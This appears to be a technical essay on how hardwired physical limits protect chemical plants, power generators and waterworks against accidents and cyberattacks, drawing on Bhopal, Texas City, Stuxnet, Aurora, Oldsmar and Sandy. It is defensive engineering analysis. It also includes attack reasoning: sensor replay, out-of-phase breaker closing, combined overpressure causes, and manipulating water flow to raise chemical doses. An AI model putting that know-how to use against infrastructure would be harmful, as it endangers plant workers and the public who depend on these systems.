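### When the discharge does the damage

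A pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, in underground tanks. On the night of 2 December 1984, a tank holding 41 tonnes of it began to heat up. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which draws on an investigation by the parent company, Union Carbide, attributes the heat to a reaction with 450 to 900 kg of water that had entered the tank. The safety valve opened, released gas for about two hours, and closed again, and the tank was still intact the next morning.

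At Bhopal, the relief valve worked as intended, but the gas it released drifted over the surrounding housing. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* reports about 2,000 deaths within a short period, and *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* reports more than 3,800.

The plant's designers had put a scrubber and a flare between the valve and the open air. The scrubber was supposed to neutralise the gas with caustic soda, but its pump was on standby and needed a person to start it. The flare was out of service for maintenance. Staff had also shut down the tank's refrigeration in June.

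The scrubber and flare might not have coped anyway, since the pressure in the tank probably averaged more than four times its design pressure during the release. An analysis published by Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019), a charity for survivors, first assigns the safety valve a failure probability of 1 in 100, but then gives it no credit until someone has confirmed that the scrubber and flare can handle the load. Owners of other plants could sensibly adopt that rule. At a modern plant, an attacker might be able to stop the scrubber's pump remotely.

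No command can make a tank release more than it holds. If the tank had held 4 tonnes, the release could not have reached 41 tonnes under any combination of failures.

During a startup at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, operators overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, and three relief valves opened to protect it. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes how the liquid then overfilled a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting discharges, and shot out of its stack, which was open to the air. The resulting explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were in or around contractors' trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the unit.

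According to the CSB, the drum served 58 relief valves, but BP had not completed the study needed to check whether the drum was big enough, and the records of its original design capacity were missing. In 2014 the American Petroleum Institute changed API 521, its guide to pressure relief, to require safer alternatives to open stacks, such as flares, wherever a flammable cloud could explode. A hardwired level switch that stopped the feed to the tower would have addressed the problem earlier, because the tower overfilled before its pressure rose too high.

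### When the reaction outruns the device

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon (9,300-litre) reactor. The first step of the recipe gave off heat, and a computerised control system injected cooling water to limit the temperature. On 19 December 2007 the cooling failed. The operator asked a colleague to call the owners, and ten minutes later the reactor burst with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people and injured 32.

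The reactor at T2 Laboratories had a rupture disc that employees said would burst at 400 pounds per square inch (28 bar). For CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), investigators repeated the recipe in sealed test cells and found two reactions. The intended one, between sodium and another ingredient, began to run away at about 177°C. Above 199°C, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, and the pressure rose by about 2,200 bar a minute. At that rate, it would go from 28 bar to the reactor's rated 41 bar in less than 0.4 seconds.

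The CSB concluded that a relief device set at 28 bar, whatever its size, was unlikely to have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun. But the existing disc would probably have been enough if it had burst at 5 bar. The ingredient and solvent would have boiled off during the first reaction, carrying heat away, and the second reaction would not have started.

The T2 accident was therefore less a failure of mechanical protection than of the knowledge used to set it. The company's chemist had never tested the recipe above 193°C, so nobody at T2 knew about the second reaction. A 5-bar disc would also have left little operating margin, because operators ran the first step at 3.4 bar.

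Other owners have made a similar mistake more recently. In November 2024, a reactor making caramel colouring exploded at a Givaudan plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. Investigators found that the sugar had decomposed in a runaway reaction, according to AIHA's *CSB* (2026). Safety+Health's *Fatal blast leads to call for better awareness of equipment limitations* reports that the relief system needed to be four times larger.

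An attacker doesn't have to understand such a reaction better than the owner does. Shutting off the cooling water may be enough.

### Relief sized for one cause at a time

Engineers usually size a relief valve for the worst single cause of overpressure, not for several at once. The Chemical Engineer's *Seven Deadly Sins* quotes the "double jeopardy" rule in API 521, under which designers don't have to assume that unrelated causes coincide. Causes count as unrelated if no process, mechanical or electrical link connects them, or if enough time normally separates them. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, estimates the chance of two independent causes occurring at nearly the same instant to be around 1 in 10,000 a year.

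The rule is sensible for accidents, but an attacker can choose the timing. Suppose that the 110-bar example vessel also has a heater. A blocked outlet would require the relief valve to pass 10 tonnes of gas an hour, and a heater stuck at full power would require 6, so the engineers fit a valve that passes 10. An attacker who causes both faults creates a need for 16. The flow of gas through an open valve rises roughly in proportion to the pressure, so the pressure would level off only at about

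$$110 \times \frac{16}{10} = 176 \text{ bar}$$

if the compressor could push that hard and the vessel survived. The valve would be open and working throughout.

The API rule, read literally, may already cover this attack. If one controller operates both the outlet valve and the heater, the two causes are electrically linked, so the designer shouldn't treat them as unrelated. *The Chemical Engineer* calls the rule one of the most dangerous statements in API 521 because engineers use it to dismiss cases without fully understanding it. Engineers can easily overlook a shared controller because it doesn't appear on a drawing of the pipes.

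Engineers can remedy this mechanically by listing the causes that share a controller or network, then sizing the relief valve and whatever it vents to for all of them occurring at once.

### Damage that builds up inside the limits

Machines can also wear out under treatment that never triggers a trip. Engineers estimate this kind of fatigue with a sum. If a machine could survive $N_1$ cycles of one kind or $N_2$ of another, and has been through $n_1$ and $n_2$ of them, the share of its life that it has used is

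$$D = \frac{n_1}{N_1} + \frac{n_2}{N_2}$$

Failure becomes likely as $D$ approaches 1. A pump that could survive 10,000 gentle starts or 500 harsh ones loses 0.2% of its life with each harsh start. An attacker who ordered one harsh start a day could wear it out in less than a year and a half.

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, had a similar purpose, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013). The plant used thousands of centrifuges, thin tubes that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at about 63,000 revolutions per minute in a near vacuum. The centrifuges broke often, so Iran had built a protection system that shut three valves to isolate any centrifuge that vibrated too much. Isolating several centrifuges raised the pressure in the rest, and the system then opened exhaust valves to lower it.

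An early version of Stuxnet, in circulation by 2007, took over this system's controllers. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so both the operators and the original control program received false data. During the replay, it isolated healthy centrifuges and kept the exhaust valves shut as gas continued to flow in. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that the attack could end when pressure near the inlet reached five times its normal value. By the institute's estimate, that pressure would bring the gas at the rotor wall close to solidifying. A solid deposit can unbalance a rotor and destroy it.

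In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler version that changed the centrifuges' speed. It commanded a speed of 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed the rotors towards 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes. The rotors normally run above several critical speeds at which they vibrate, and can break each time they pass through one.

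Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation.

Kenexis contends that overspeed and overpressure devices on the centrifuges could have prevented most of Stuxnet's physical damage. This is a good argument about the fast run. Stuxnet ordered a speed 34% above normal, which raises the stress on a rotor by about 80%. Albright and colleagues calculated that this speed was very close to the most the aluminium could withstand. Stuxnet also switched off the drives' own warnings and safety controls. A device independent of the software would have ended the run early by cutting the power at 110% of normal speed. An off-centre trip bolt might have unbalanced such a delicate rotor, but a hardwired circuit could have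 measured the frequency of the motor's supply instead.

The same device would not have stopped the slow run, because the speed never went above normal. It might even have added to the damage, since cutting the power sends a rotor down through its critical speeds. A device that kept the rotors from slowing would also prevent operators from shutting them down.

Pressure is a harder case because an ordinary relief valve opens to the atmosphere. The gas at Natanz was far below atmospheric pressure, so an open valve would have let air in. The valve would have had to open into the plant's evacuated dump system instead. If it had been set to open just below the pressure at which the gas solidifies, it might have prevented the worst outcome.

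Langner doubts that the attackers wanted the gas to solidify, because that would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and given the attack away. The code monitored the pressure so closely that he thinks it was meant to strain the rotors and shorten their lives. A valve set low enough to prevent the strain would probably have opened often during normal operation, because broken centrifuges kept disturbing the pressure. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks that the attackers wanted to destroy centrifuges and changed methods because the first method destroyed too few. If so, a valve would have been more useful.

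Kenexis's claim therefore holds for the overspeed run and perhaps for extreme pressure, but not for the slow run or for moderate strain. Nobody outside the plant knows how many rotors broke in each phase, so "most" is a guess. To guard against slow damage, the owner would have needed a recorder with its own sensors and no connection to the controllers. Langner notes that staff could have heard the rotors slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

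### When the device measures the wrong thing

In the 2007 Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory, a team destroyed a diesel generator by repeatedly reconnecting it to the grid at the wrong moment. A generator can safely join the grid only when its voltage rises and falls in step with the grid's. The team opened the circuit breaker between the two, let them drift out of step, and closed the breaker again. Each time, the grid forced the generator back into step. Torque reportedly reached five times its normal value (Zeller, 2011, *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*). After more than a dozen jolts, white smoke filled the room, and the engine was fit only for scrap.

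An overspeed trip is little help here. If the generator runs faster than the grid by $\Delta f$ cycles a second, then after $t$ seconds it is out of step by an angle

$$\delta = 360^\circ \times \Delta f \times t$$

and the voltage across the open breaker is $2V\sin(\delta/2)$, where $V$ is the normal voltage. A generator at 62 cycles a second beside an American grid at 60 is only 3.3% fast, well below a typical overspeed limit of 110%. After a quarter of a second it is 180 degrees out of step, and the breaker has twice the normal voltage across it.

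Traditional generator protection also takes about a quarter of a second to act, which is long enough for an Aurora attack to take place. Relays average their readings and wait briefly so that small disturbances don't disconnect the generator.

Another kind of relay, the synchronism check, does measure the right quantity and blocks a breaker from closing unless the two sides match. Zeller says a modern one can recognise a mismatch within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. The test generator's relay had this function, but the team disabled it as part of the simulated attack. Control Global's *18 years later* gives a conflicting account, in which the team did not alter the relays and used their existing settings.

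The remedy depends on whether the team disabled the check, which is disputed. If it did, a second relay with no communications could have blocked the closing. Zeller, whose employer makes protective relays, recommends one. If the check was working, the owner needs more than a second relay. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* argues that these relays don't stop the attack, and that tighter settings on existing protection would cause nuisance trips.

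Zeller concedes that an attacker can use a breaker elsewhere on the grid, in which case a check at the generator's own breaker finds no mismatch to block. The owner therefore has to protect every breaker that could separate the generator from the grid. A simple hardwired timer that delays closing helps against a fast attack, but an attacker can get around it by opening one breaker and closing another in parallel.

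Accidents show that people can easily miss this kind of harm. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (2022) describes a Canadian utility that was commissioning equipment in 2021. After a disturbance, one generator tripped, and the crew found a mistake in its governor's code that seemed to explain the trip. Another generator did not trip or raise any unusual alarm. The crew suspected that a breaker had closed at a slightly wrong angle. They did not consider that it might have closed 180 degrees out of phase, and they continued the tests.

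### When the shutdown is the harm

Most protective devices are designed on the assumption that a stopped plant is safe. That is usually true for people on the site, but customers may depend on the plant for electricity, water or heat. Triton's accidental shutdowns interrupted a petrochemical company's production, but a deliberate shutdown of a city's heating plant in midwinter could kill people.

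The early version of Stuxnet attacked centrifuges through their own protection system. It closed valves that were meant to save the rest of the centrifuges when one broke, and closed was the position that the valves' designers considered safe. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, it closed 330 valves in each group it attacked, on 110 of the group's 164 centrifuges.

An attacker can still force a shutdown when the protective device is mechanical. For example, an attacker who controls the steam valves can speed a turbine up until its overspeed bolt trips it. Voting between several channels won't prevent this trip, because all of them correctly measure a dangerous speed. A burst rupture disc also has to be replaced, so restoring a mechanical device can take longer than resetting a computer from the control room.

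Like relief valves, grid reserves are sized for failures that happen one at a time. Grid operators normally hold enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest generator, and sometimes a few more. If an attacker trips ten 500-megawatt units together, the grid loses 5,000 megawatts, even if every turbine survives.

For most plants, the trip is still worth having, because a wrecked turbine takes months to replace, while a tripped one may restart the same day. But the owner has to plan separately for the outage, with stored water, backup boilers or a way to restart by hand when the control system can't be trusted.

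### Bad product from a healthy plant

A plant can run within every pressure, temperature and speed limit and still make something harmful or useless. In one scenario for the early Stuxnet attack, the outlet valves stay open and, after a few risky moments, the centrifuges stabilize and produce less-enriched uranium. A more familiar danger is drinking water with the wrong chemical dose, which may be delivered by undamaged pumps and pipes.

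Off-specification product can also contribute to a later accident. In October 1984, staff at Bhopal ran a distillation column hotter than usual, and the methyl isocyanate it produced contained 12% to 16% chloroform, when the specification allowed at most 0.5%. They sent it to the ordinary storage tank instead of the one for rejected product. Loss Prevention Bulletin explains that when water entered the tank six weeks later, heat broke down the chloroform and the mixture corroded the steel, releasing iron that sped up the reaction.

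A relief valve can't measure purity. The nearest equivalent is to hold the batch while a person takes a sample and tests it on equipment with no connection to the plant. This works for a tank of chemicals but less well for a continuous flow, and it detects only the contaminants that the laboratory tests for.

### Interactions and single limits

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has built a theory of safety around cases like these. Leveson argues that accidents often come from interactions between parts that are all working as designed, so adding a reliable device to each part doesn't make the whole system safe. Analysts using the method based on this theory check whether a controller could cause harm by giving a control action, failing to give it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopping it too soon or too late. Closing a breaker is normally harmless, but Aurora made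 it destructive through timing alone.

This is a strong objection to any claim that springs and relays can make a plant safe against cyberattack. It also applies to the devices themselves, because adding a trip adds an interaction, as with the overspeed device for the Natanz rotors.

A good device works regardless of which interaction caused the danger. A relief valve with enough capacity limits the pressure whether the cause was a stuck valve, a confused operator or a malicious program. ISA argued similarly in 2016 that cyberattacks rarely damage process plants and that safeguards built for accidents work equally well against deliberate failures. The rarity of damage is weak evidence, since few attackers may have tried, and the combined attack on the heated vessel shows that these safeguards don't always work as well against deliberate failures as against accidents.

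But the two views are compatible. If a plant has 40 dangerous scenarios and adequate physical limits cover 25 of them, engineers can spend their time on the other 15. Leveson's kind of analysis is most useful for those 15, and for checking that the limits on the other 25 still hold when several things go wrong together. Whether a physical limit can adequately cover a scenario depends mainly on whether engineers can express the harm as one quantity, at one place, with a value it must never pass.

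| Harm | Device | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic or flammable discharge | Relief valve | The vented material, unless a scrubber or flare can treat it |
| Runaway reaction | Rupture disc that bursts early enough | Reactions that nobody has tested, or that are too fast to vent |
| Several causes of overpressure at once | Relief valve sized for the largest single cause | Pressure above the vessel's rating |
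| Gradual wear | Overspeed or overpressure device | Repeated strain below the limit, and harmful slowdowns |
| Reconnection out of step | Synchronism-check relay with no communications | Any breaker that lacks one |
| Loss of power, water or heat | None, because the trip causes the loss | The outage, until backup supplies or a restart end it |
| Bad product | None on the equipment; a separate test of the product | Contaminants that the test doesn't cover, and continuous flows |

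## How tightly can a fixed limit be set? Chemical dosing in water treatment

A physical limit can restrict how much of an ingredient goes into a product, even though a spring or a relay can't measure the product's purity. Waterworks use pumps of known size to add chemicals that are useful in small doses and dangerous in large ones. It is therefore possible to calculate how much protection a pump's size provides, and under what conditions that protection weakens.

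### Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, the setpoint for the dose of sodium hydroxide at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Sodium hydroxide, or lye, makes water less acidic but burns skin when concentrated. The plant supplied 15,000 customers. Connecticut Public (2021) reported that an operator's cursor had moved on its own and that the operator quickly reset the number. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and pH alarms would have sounded first.

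CyOTE (2025), a case study on an Idaho National Laboratory website, attributes the change to an adversary with remote access. But Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, called the episode a "non-event" and blamed an employee's error, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). The FBI told CyberScoop that it "was not able to confirm" a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence that hackers try to poison water, though someone may have broken in. The incident is still a useful test for a designer because a pump responds to a setpoint of 11,100 in the same way no matter who typed it.

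### What a pump can deliver

The dose depends on three quantities:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{pump rate} \times \text{solution strength}}{\text{water flow}}$$

Suppose a plant treats 10 million litres of water a day and doses it with 50% caustic, which contains about 0.765 kg of sodium hydroxide per litre. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Oldsmar. One part per million in water is about 1 milligram per litre, so a dose of 100 parts per million needs 1,000 kg of sodium hydroxide a day, or about 54 litres of solution an hour. A dose of 11,100 parts per million needs about 6,000 litres an hour. At that rate, the plant would use up a 30-day supply for the lower dose in six and a half hours.

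If the plant's pump cannot exceed 80 litres an hour, the dose cannot exceed about 147 mg/L at full flow, whatever number is on the screen. That is far below 11,100, but it may still be unsafe. If nothing in the water neutralised the extra 47 mg/L, the pH would rise to about 11.1. A pH of 11 or more can irritate skin and eyes, according to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*, which describes an accident with a similar chemical. Dissolved minerals in most water would absorb some of the excess, so the designer has to test the plant's own water before choosing the cap.

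The cap also loosens as the water flow falls, because the same pump is then dosing less water:

| Water flow (million litres a day) | Pump rate needed for 100 mg/L | Highest dose from an 80 L/h pump |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 82 L/h | 98 mg/L |
| 10 | 54 L/h | 147 mg/L |
| 5 | 27 L/h | 294 mg/L |
| 2 | 11 L/h | 735 mg/L |
| 0.5 | 3 L/h | 2,940 mg/L |

A plant might normally run at a fifth of full flow on winter nights, which allows a dose of 735 mg/L. But an attacker who controls the water pumps or valves can also set the flow, so the designer has to use the lowest flow at which the dosing pump can still run. That flow may be far below the plant's normal minimum.

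### Why pumps are often too big

Engineers ordinarily choose larger pumps than this. The Connecticut Department of Public Health's *Liquid Chemical Feed System Design and Installation Guidelines* (2008) recommend a pump that meets the calculated need near the middle of its range, which leaves room for adjustment and growth. For a diaphragm pump, that means 50% of stroke length and 50% of speed. Output is roughly proportional to their product, so the pump would use only about a quarter of its capacity. At the example plant, such a pump could deliver about 400 mg/L at full flow and 2,000 mg/L at a fifth of that flow.

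The Ten States Standards, a design guide from a board of states and provinces around the Great Lakes and upper Mississippi, limit this oversizing indirectly. The 2012 edition, hosted by the Minnesota Department of Health, prohibits running a dosing pump below 20% of its range, or below 10% if it has two independent adjustments, such as stroke length and speed. The department's *10 States Standards* page lists a 2022 edition as current. A pump that meets the 10% limit cannot deliver more than ten times the intended dose while the flow stays within its design range. The 80-litre pump would run at 14% on a winter night, so it would need both adjustments.

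The same standards also loosen the cap by requiring a standby for any pump that protects the supply, with enough capacity to replace the largest one. If an attacker can run both 80-litre pumps together, the highest dose doubles. A manual changeover switch that can power only one pump at a time prevents this while keeping the spare available.

Designers can also tighten the cap with a mechanical stop. A diaphragm pump moves a fixed volume with each stroke, so a pump rated at 160 litres an hour can't exceed 80 with its stroke locked at half length, even if a computer runs it at full speed. The stop has to be a physical part because some pumps accept remote commands for stroke length as well as speed.

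Two pumps of different sizes can cover a wide range of flows with a lower maximum dose than one pump can. Suppose a 36-litre pump runs when the flow is between 2 and 4.5 million litres a day, and the 80-litre pump runs only above that. Hardwired flow switches control which pump gets power, and neither gets any below 2 million. The highest possible dose is then about 330 mg/L instead of 735, and the plant can still deliver 100 mg/L at every flow from 2 to 10 million litres a day. More pumps would lower the highest possible dose further, but each one adds a switch that can stick.

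### Overdoses without an attacker

Accidental overdoses have injured and killed people. In May 1992, too much fluoride entered the water at Hooper Bay, a village in Alaska. The Indian Health Service estimates that 296 people became ill, and one died. Many tribal water systems stopped adding fluoride afterwards. In April 2007, a malfunction at the treatment plant in Spencer, Massachusetts, released too much sodium hydroxide. UPI (2007) reported that at least 93 people had gone to hospital, and CBS News' *Lye In Water Blamed For Burns, Rashes* describes residents with burns after showering.

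The chain of events is better documented at Sandy, Utah. On 5 February 2019, a fluoride pump started at a well that had been idle since 2016 and released 14 gallons (53 litres) of concentrated acid. One water sample contained 151.5 mg/L of fluoride, compared with a legal limit of 4 mg/L, according to KSL's *Sandy hit with 3 drinking water violations*.

City officials first blamed a power cut, but *Redacted Final Report* (2019), from a law firm's investigation, noted that the electricity company had reported none in the area. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New report investigates causes, response to Sandy over-fluoridation incident last year* (2020) says an engineering firm later found two main causes: staff had left the pump in a manual setting during a computer upgrade, and a faulty flow switch had falsely indicated that the pump could not run. When somebody cleared a communication alarm, the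 flow switch's alarm cleared too, and the pump started. The Deseret News, reporting on the same investigation, also says the switch was stuck, but says there was no sign that it was faulty.

Clearing an alarm should not have been able to start the pump, whichever newspaper is right about the switch. The Connecticut guidelines call for a flow switch wired in series with the dosing pump, so that the pump's power passes through the switch and is cut when the water stops flowing. They also recommend connecting the dosing pump to the well pump's starter, but not as the only safeguard, because a well pump can run against a closed valve without moving any water.

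At Sandy the well pump was off, so a connection to its starter should have kept the fluoride pump off even with the flow switch stuck, unless the manual setting bypassed that connection. The Ten States Standards require automatic dosing controls to allow manual override, which operators need when a computer fails. The override should bypass the computer but leave the hardwired interlocks in the circuit.

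The city's own, simpler remedy was to unplug the fluoride pumps at idle wells and close their discharge valves, according to KSL's *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation continuing*. No command can start an unplugged pump, but this protection depends on someone remembering to unplug it.

### Day tanks

A day tank limits how much chemical can reach the water before a person refills it. An attacker who can refill it remotely has access to the whole bulk tank. The Ten States Standards say a day tank should hold no more than 30 hours' supply, and they prohibit automatic refilling unless the regulator allows it. Connecticut recommends a "deadman" switch or valve for refilling, which stops the transfer when the operator lets go.

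*Fluoridation Facts* (2025), published by the American Dental Association, which supports fluoridation, calls the day tank the most reliable protection against overfeeding. The tank reliably limits the total dose, but not the concentration. The example plant's day tank would hold about 1,630 litres of caustic, and the 80-litre-an-hour pump would take 20 hours to empty it. At a fifth of the water flow, customers could get 735 mg/L throughout. If staff filled the tank only with what they expected to use in 30 hours at low flow, the pump would empty it in four hours.

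Sandy shows the same weakness. Fluoridation acid typically contains about 0.22 kg of fluoride per litre. To reach the American target of 0.7 mg/L, the example plant would use about 32 litres of acid a day, so its day tank could hold 40 litres. The 53 litres released at Sandy caused harm because they entered standing water, which barely diluted them. A 40-litre tank would have reduced the release by only about a quarter.

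Utah's fluoride rule, as Justia reproduces it, requires a secondary control against overfeeding. This can be a day tank, a flow switch or the plant's remote control system, though sites without staff generally need a day tank. A staffed plant could therefore comply without a physical backup, relying on software for both its main and secondary controls.

### Weaker chemicals and siphons

Diluting the caustic would do little to make the pump less dangerous. If the plant switched from 50% to 25% caustic, it would need a pump more than twice as large to deliver the normal dose, so the highest possible dose would be about the same. The change could also introduce a new hazard. If a supplier delivered 50% caustic to a tank meant for 25%, the highest possible dose at full flow would rise from 147 to about 350 mg/L. A weaker solution helps mainly when a fixed volume escapes, as at Sandy.

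A saturator keeps the solution weak without relying on anyone to mix it correctly. Water rises through a bed of sodium fluoride powder and dissolves as much as it can hold, about 40 grams per litre, of which 18 grams is fluoride. Adding more powder doesn't make the solution stronger. If Sandy's 53 litres had come from a saturator, they would have contained about 1 kg of fluoride instead of 12 kg.

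Replacing the chemical can reduce the hazard further. On the day of the Spencer accident, MWRA (2007), the water authority for the Boston area, said it used sodium carbonate, a dry chemical, instead of sodium hydroxide. In pure water, 11,000 mg/L of sodium hydroxide gives a pH of about 13.4, while the same concentration of sodium carbonate gives about 11.7. A pH of 11.7 can still irritate skin, so the plant still needs a limit on its feeder.

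A pump's size doesn't limit the dose if the chemical can flow without being pumped. When the pressure in the water pipe drops below the pressure in the chemical line, liquid can siphon through a stopped or damaged pump. In one American town, a faulty feed pump let saturated fluoride solution siphon from its tank into a reservoir. The saturator had limited the solution's strength, but tap water from a nearby house still contained 200 mg/L of fluoride, 50 times the legal limit.

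An anti-siphon valve has a spring that keeps it shut until the pump pushes it open, so suction from the water pipe cannot open it. The Ten States Standards require two on most fluoride systems, and the New Jersey Administrative Code also requires the feed line to loop above the top of the chemical tank. Like a relief valve, an anti-siphon valve can fail without anyone noticing. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Design and Operations Policy Concerning Fluoride Feed Systems* (2012) calls for operators to test the valves twice a year and take them apart once a year.

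### A hardwired pH cut-off

Unlike all these measures, which limit the ingredients, a pH cut-off responds to the pH of the treated water, so it works at any flow and with any strength of caustic. A probe in the treated water sends its reading to an analog relay of the kind described earlier, and the relay cuts power to the caustic pump when the pH exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 9.5.

The cut-off can't remove caustic from water that has already been dosed. At a fifth of full flow, if water takes five minutes to travel from the injection point to the probe, about 7,000 litres will have received too much caustic before the pump stops. A large storage tank downstream would dilute this water, but a pipe leading straight to customers would not.

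Probes also drift and get dirty. One that sticks at pH 8 will never trip the pump, so the owner needs to calibrate probes regularly and preferably install a second one with its own relay. An overdose of potassium hydroxide at Oxford, Massachusetts, in June 2021 shows why detection needs this care. WaterWorld reported that several mechanical failures caused the overdose, and that the water company began investigating after a customer reported a rash and "slippery" water in the shower.

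Arkansas doesn't allow an in-line analyser to control a fluoride pump, although it allows the pump's rate to follow the water flow. The rule is sensible because an analyser that reads low would make the pump add more fluoride. A pH cut-off avoids this problem if it can only stop the pump.

### Too little disinfectant

Stopping the pump is a poor safeguard for chlorine, because too little chlorine can let bacteria and viruses survive treatment and make thousands of people ill. Connecticut recommends shutting down chemical feeds automatically when a reading is too high or too low, except for chlorination. An upper limit on a pump can't stop an attacker from setting its rate to zero, and every added interlock gives the attacker another way to shut it off. Even the attackers who locked American water operators out of their controllers in 2026 could have interrupted disinfection without understanding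 the chemistry.

A small second feeder can set a minimum chlorine dose. It would run at a fixed rate whenever the main water pump had power, with no connection to the control system. If it added 0.5 mg/L of chlorine at full flow, it would add 2.5 mg/L at a fifth of the flow, still below the yearly average of 4 mg/L that US rules allow. But 0.5 mg/L may be too little for dirty water, and the feeder can clog or run out of chlorine.

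The owner could also wire the water pumps to stop when chlorine dosing stops. That keeps untreated water out of the pipes, but it lets an attacker cause an outage by disrupting the dosing. Stored water gives operators some time to respond, but if the tanks run empty, the pipes lose pressure and can draw in contaminated groundwater through leaks. This interlock therefore suits plants with plenty of storage.

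Hand measurements can detect doses that are too low as well as too high. The Ten States Standards call for an independent way to calculate how much chemical the plant feeds each day, and they require a scale or a visible gauge on day tanks. At full flow, the example plant should use about 1,300 litres of caustic a day. If the tank shows that only 200 litres have been used, an operator can tell that the dose is too low even if the screen looks normal. A daily check may come too late for chlorine, which needs a separate test of the water several times a day.

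### Room for summer and emergencies

A tight cap can also cause underdosing. If summer demand rises to 15 million litres a day, the 80-litre caustic pump can deliver only 98 mg/L. That small shortfall would probably do little harm, but if the river changed and the water needed 130 mg/L, the plant would have to cut its output or send out water that corrodes pipes. A tight cap on chlorine could prevent operators from raising the dose after sewage had entered the supply.

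One compromise is to change the stroke stop with the seasons. A technician might raise the limit to 120 litres an hour in May and return it to 80 in October. If the technician forgets the October visit, the limit stays 50% too high all winter, when the flow is lowest. A similar lapse left safety controllers at Petro Rabigh with their keys in "program".

For emergencies, the plant could keep a larger pump on site but unplugged. The Ten States Standards recommend a non-standard socket for fluoride pumps, which makes it harder to bypass the interlock by plugging the pump into an ordinary outlet. The larger pump could have its own plug, fitting a socket that staff keep locked. Someone would have to connect it in person, which might take minutes at a staffed waterworks but hours at a remote well in a snowstorm.

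## What hardwired protection costs an optimized plant

A waterworks that keeps its emergency pump unplugged for protection may face hours of delay when it needs the pump. At plants where software continuously looks for the cheapest way to run, physical limits can also cost money in ordinary weeks, through lost output, false shutdowns and extra labour. Owners publish few of these costs, so several figures below are illustrative.

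### Operating margin

A fixed limit reduces output only if the plant would otherwise run close to it. The example vessel from earlier sections runs best at 80 bar, and its relief valve opens at 110 bar, so the valve does not reduce production. Even if the owner wanted a higher pressure, the safety instrumented system (SIS) would stop the compressor at 100 bar, before the valve opened.

The cost is greater for a gas vessel that makes more product at higher pressure and has a relief valve set at 10 bar. In *Complying with operating pressure limits in boilers and pressure vessels*, Mathias advises running such a vessel at no more than 90% of the valve's opening pressure, or 9 bar. The spring in the 10-bar valve described earlier holds it shut with a force of 1,000 N. Gas at 9 bar pushes against it with 900 N, which leaves 100 N to keep the valve tight. At 9.8 bar only 20 N remains, and gas starts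 to leak.

The leak wastes gas and can also disable the valve. Mathias warns that leaking material can lodge between the moving parts and lock them, and that vibration can loosen the nut that secures the spring's adjusting screw. An owner who runs at 9.8 bar to gain output may therefore raise the valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

Many plants leave a wider gap. *Ludwig's Applied Process Design for Chemical and Petrochemical Plants* suggests setting the valve 15% to 20% above normal operating pressure in this range, which puts normal operation at 8.3 to 8.7 bar. Some of that gap allows for fluctuation. If the pressure swings 0.5 bar either way, operators have to hold the average at 8.5 bar to keep the peaks at 9 bar.

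A better controller, learned or conventional, might reduce the swings to 0.1 bar and let the average rise to 8.9 bar. If output rises in proportion to pressure, the plant makes nearly 5% more product. After that, even perfect control could add only about 1%, because the pressure must still stay at or below 9 bar on account of the spring.

Other kinds of valve allow a smaller gap:

| Valve set at 10 bar, for gas | Highest running pressure | Drawback |
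|---|---|---|
| Spring-loaded, metal seat | 9.0 bar | Leaks if the plant runs closer |
| Spring-loaded, soft seat | 9.5 bar | Closes again only at about 9.3 bar; the seat can't withstand some temperatures and chemicals |
| Pilot-operated | 9.5 to 9.8 bar | Has more parts, and dirt can block its narrow passages |

In a pilot-operated valve, the vessel's own gas holds the main valve shut by pressing on the top of a piston. The piston's area might be 30% larger than the opening beneath it, so the seal gets tighter as the pressure rises. When the pressure reaches 10 bar, a small spring-loaded valve, the pilot, releases the gas above the piston, and the main valve opens. These valves can stay tight up to 98% of their opening pressure, according to Valve Magazine's *Fundamental operation of pilot operated safety relief valves*.

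Raising the operating pressure from 9 to 9.8 bar would add almost 9% to this vessel's output, and software still could not command the valve. But a pilot-operated valve's main valve could stay shut if its sensing tube were blocked, so this type suits clean gas better than a fluid that leaves deposits. If a brief spike opens the soft-seated spring valve while the plant is running at 9.5 bar, the valve will keep venting until operators bring the pressure down to about 9.3 bar.

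Replacing the relief valve with an SIS would not recover the whole gap either. The vessel's rating still sets the maximum pressure, and an electronic trip has to act below that pressure to allow for sensor error and the time its valves take to close. The owner of a new plant could instead buy a vessel rated for 12 bar, set the relief valve at 12 bar and run at up to 10.8 bar.

The gains companies have reported from learned controllers came mostly from using less energy or steam, so relief valves probably cost those plants little. The operating margin will matter more in plants whose software has already achieved the easier savings.

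### False shutdowns

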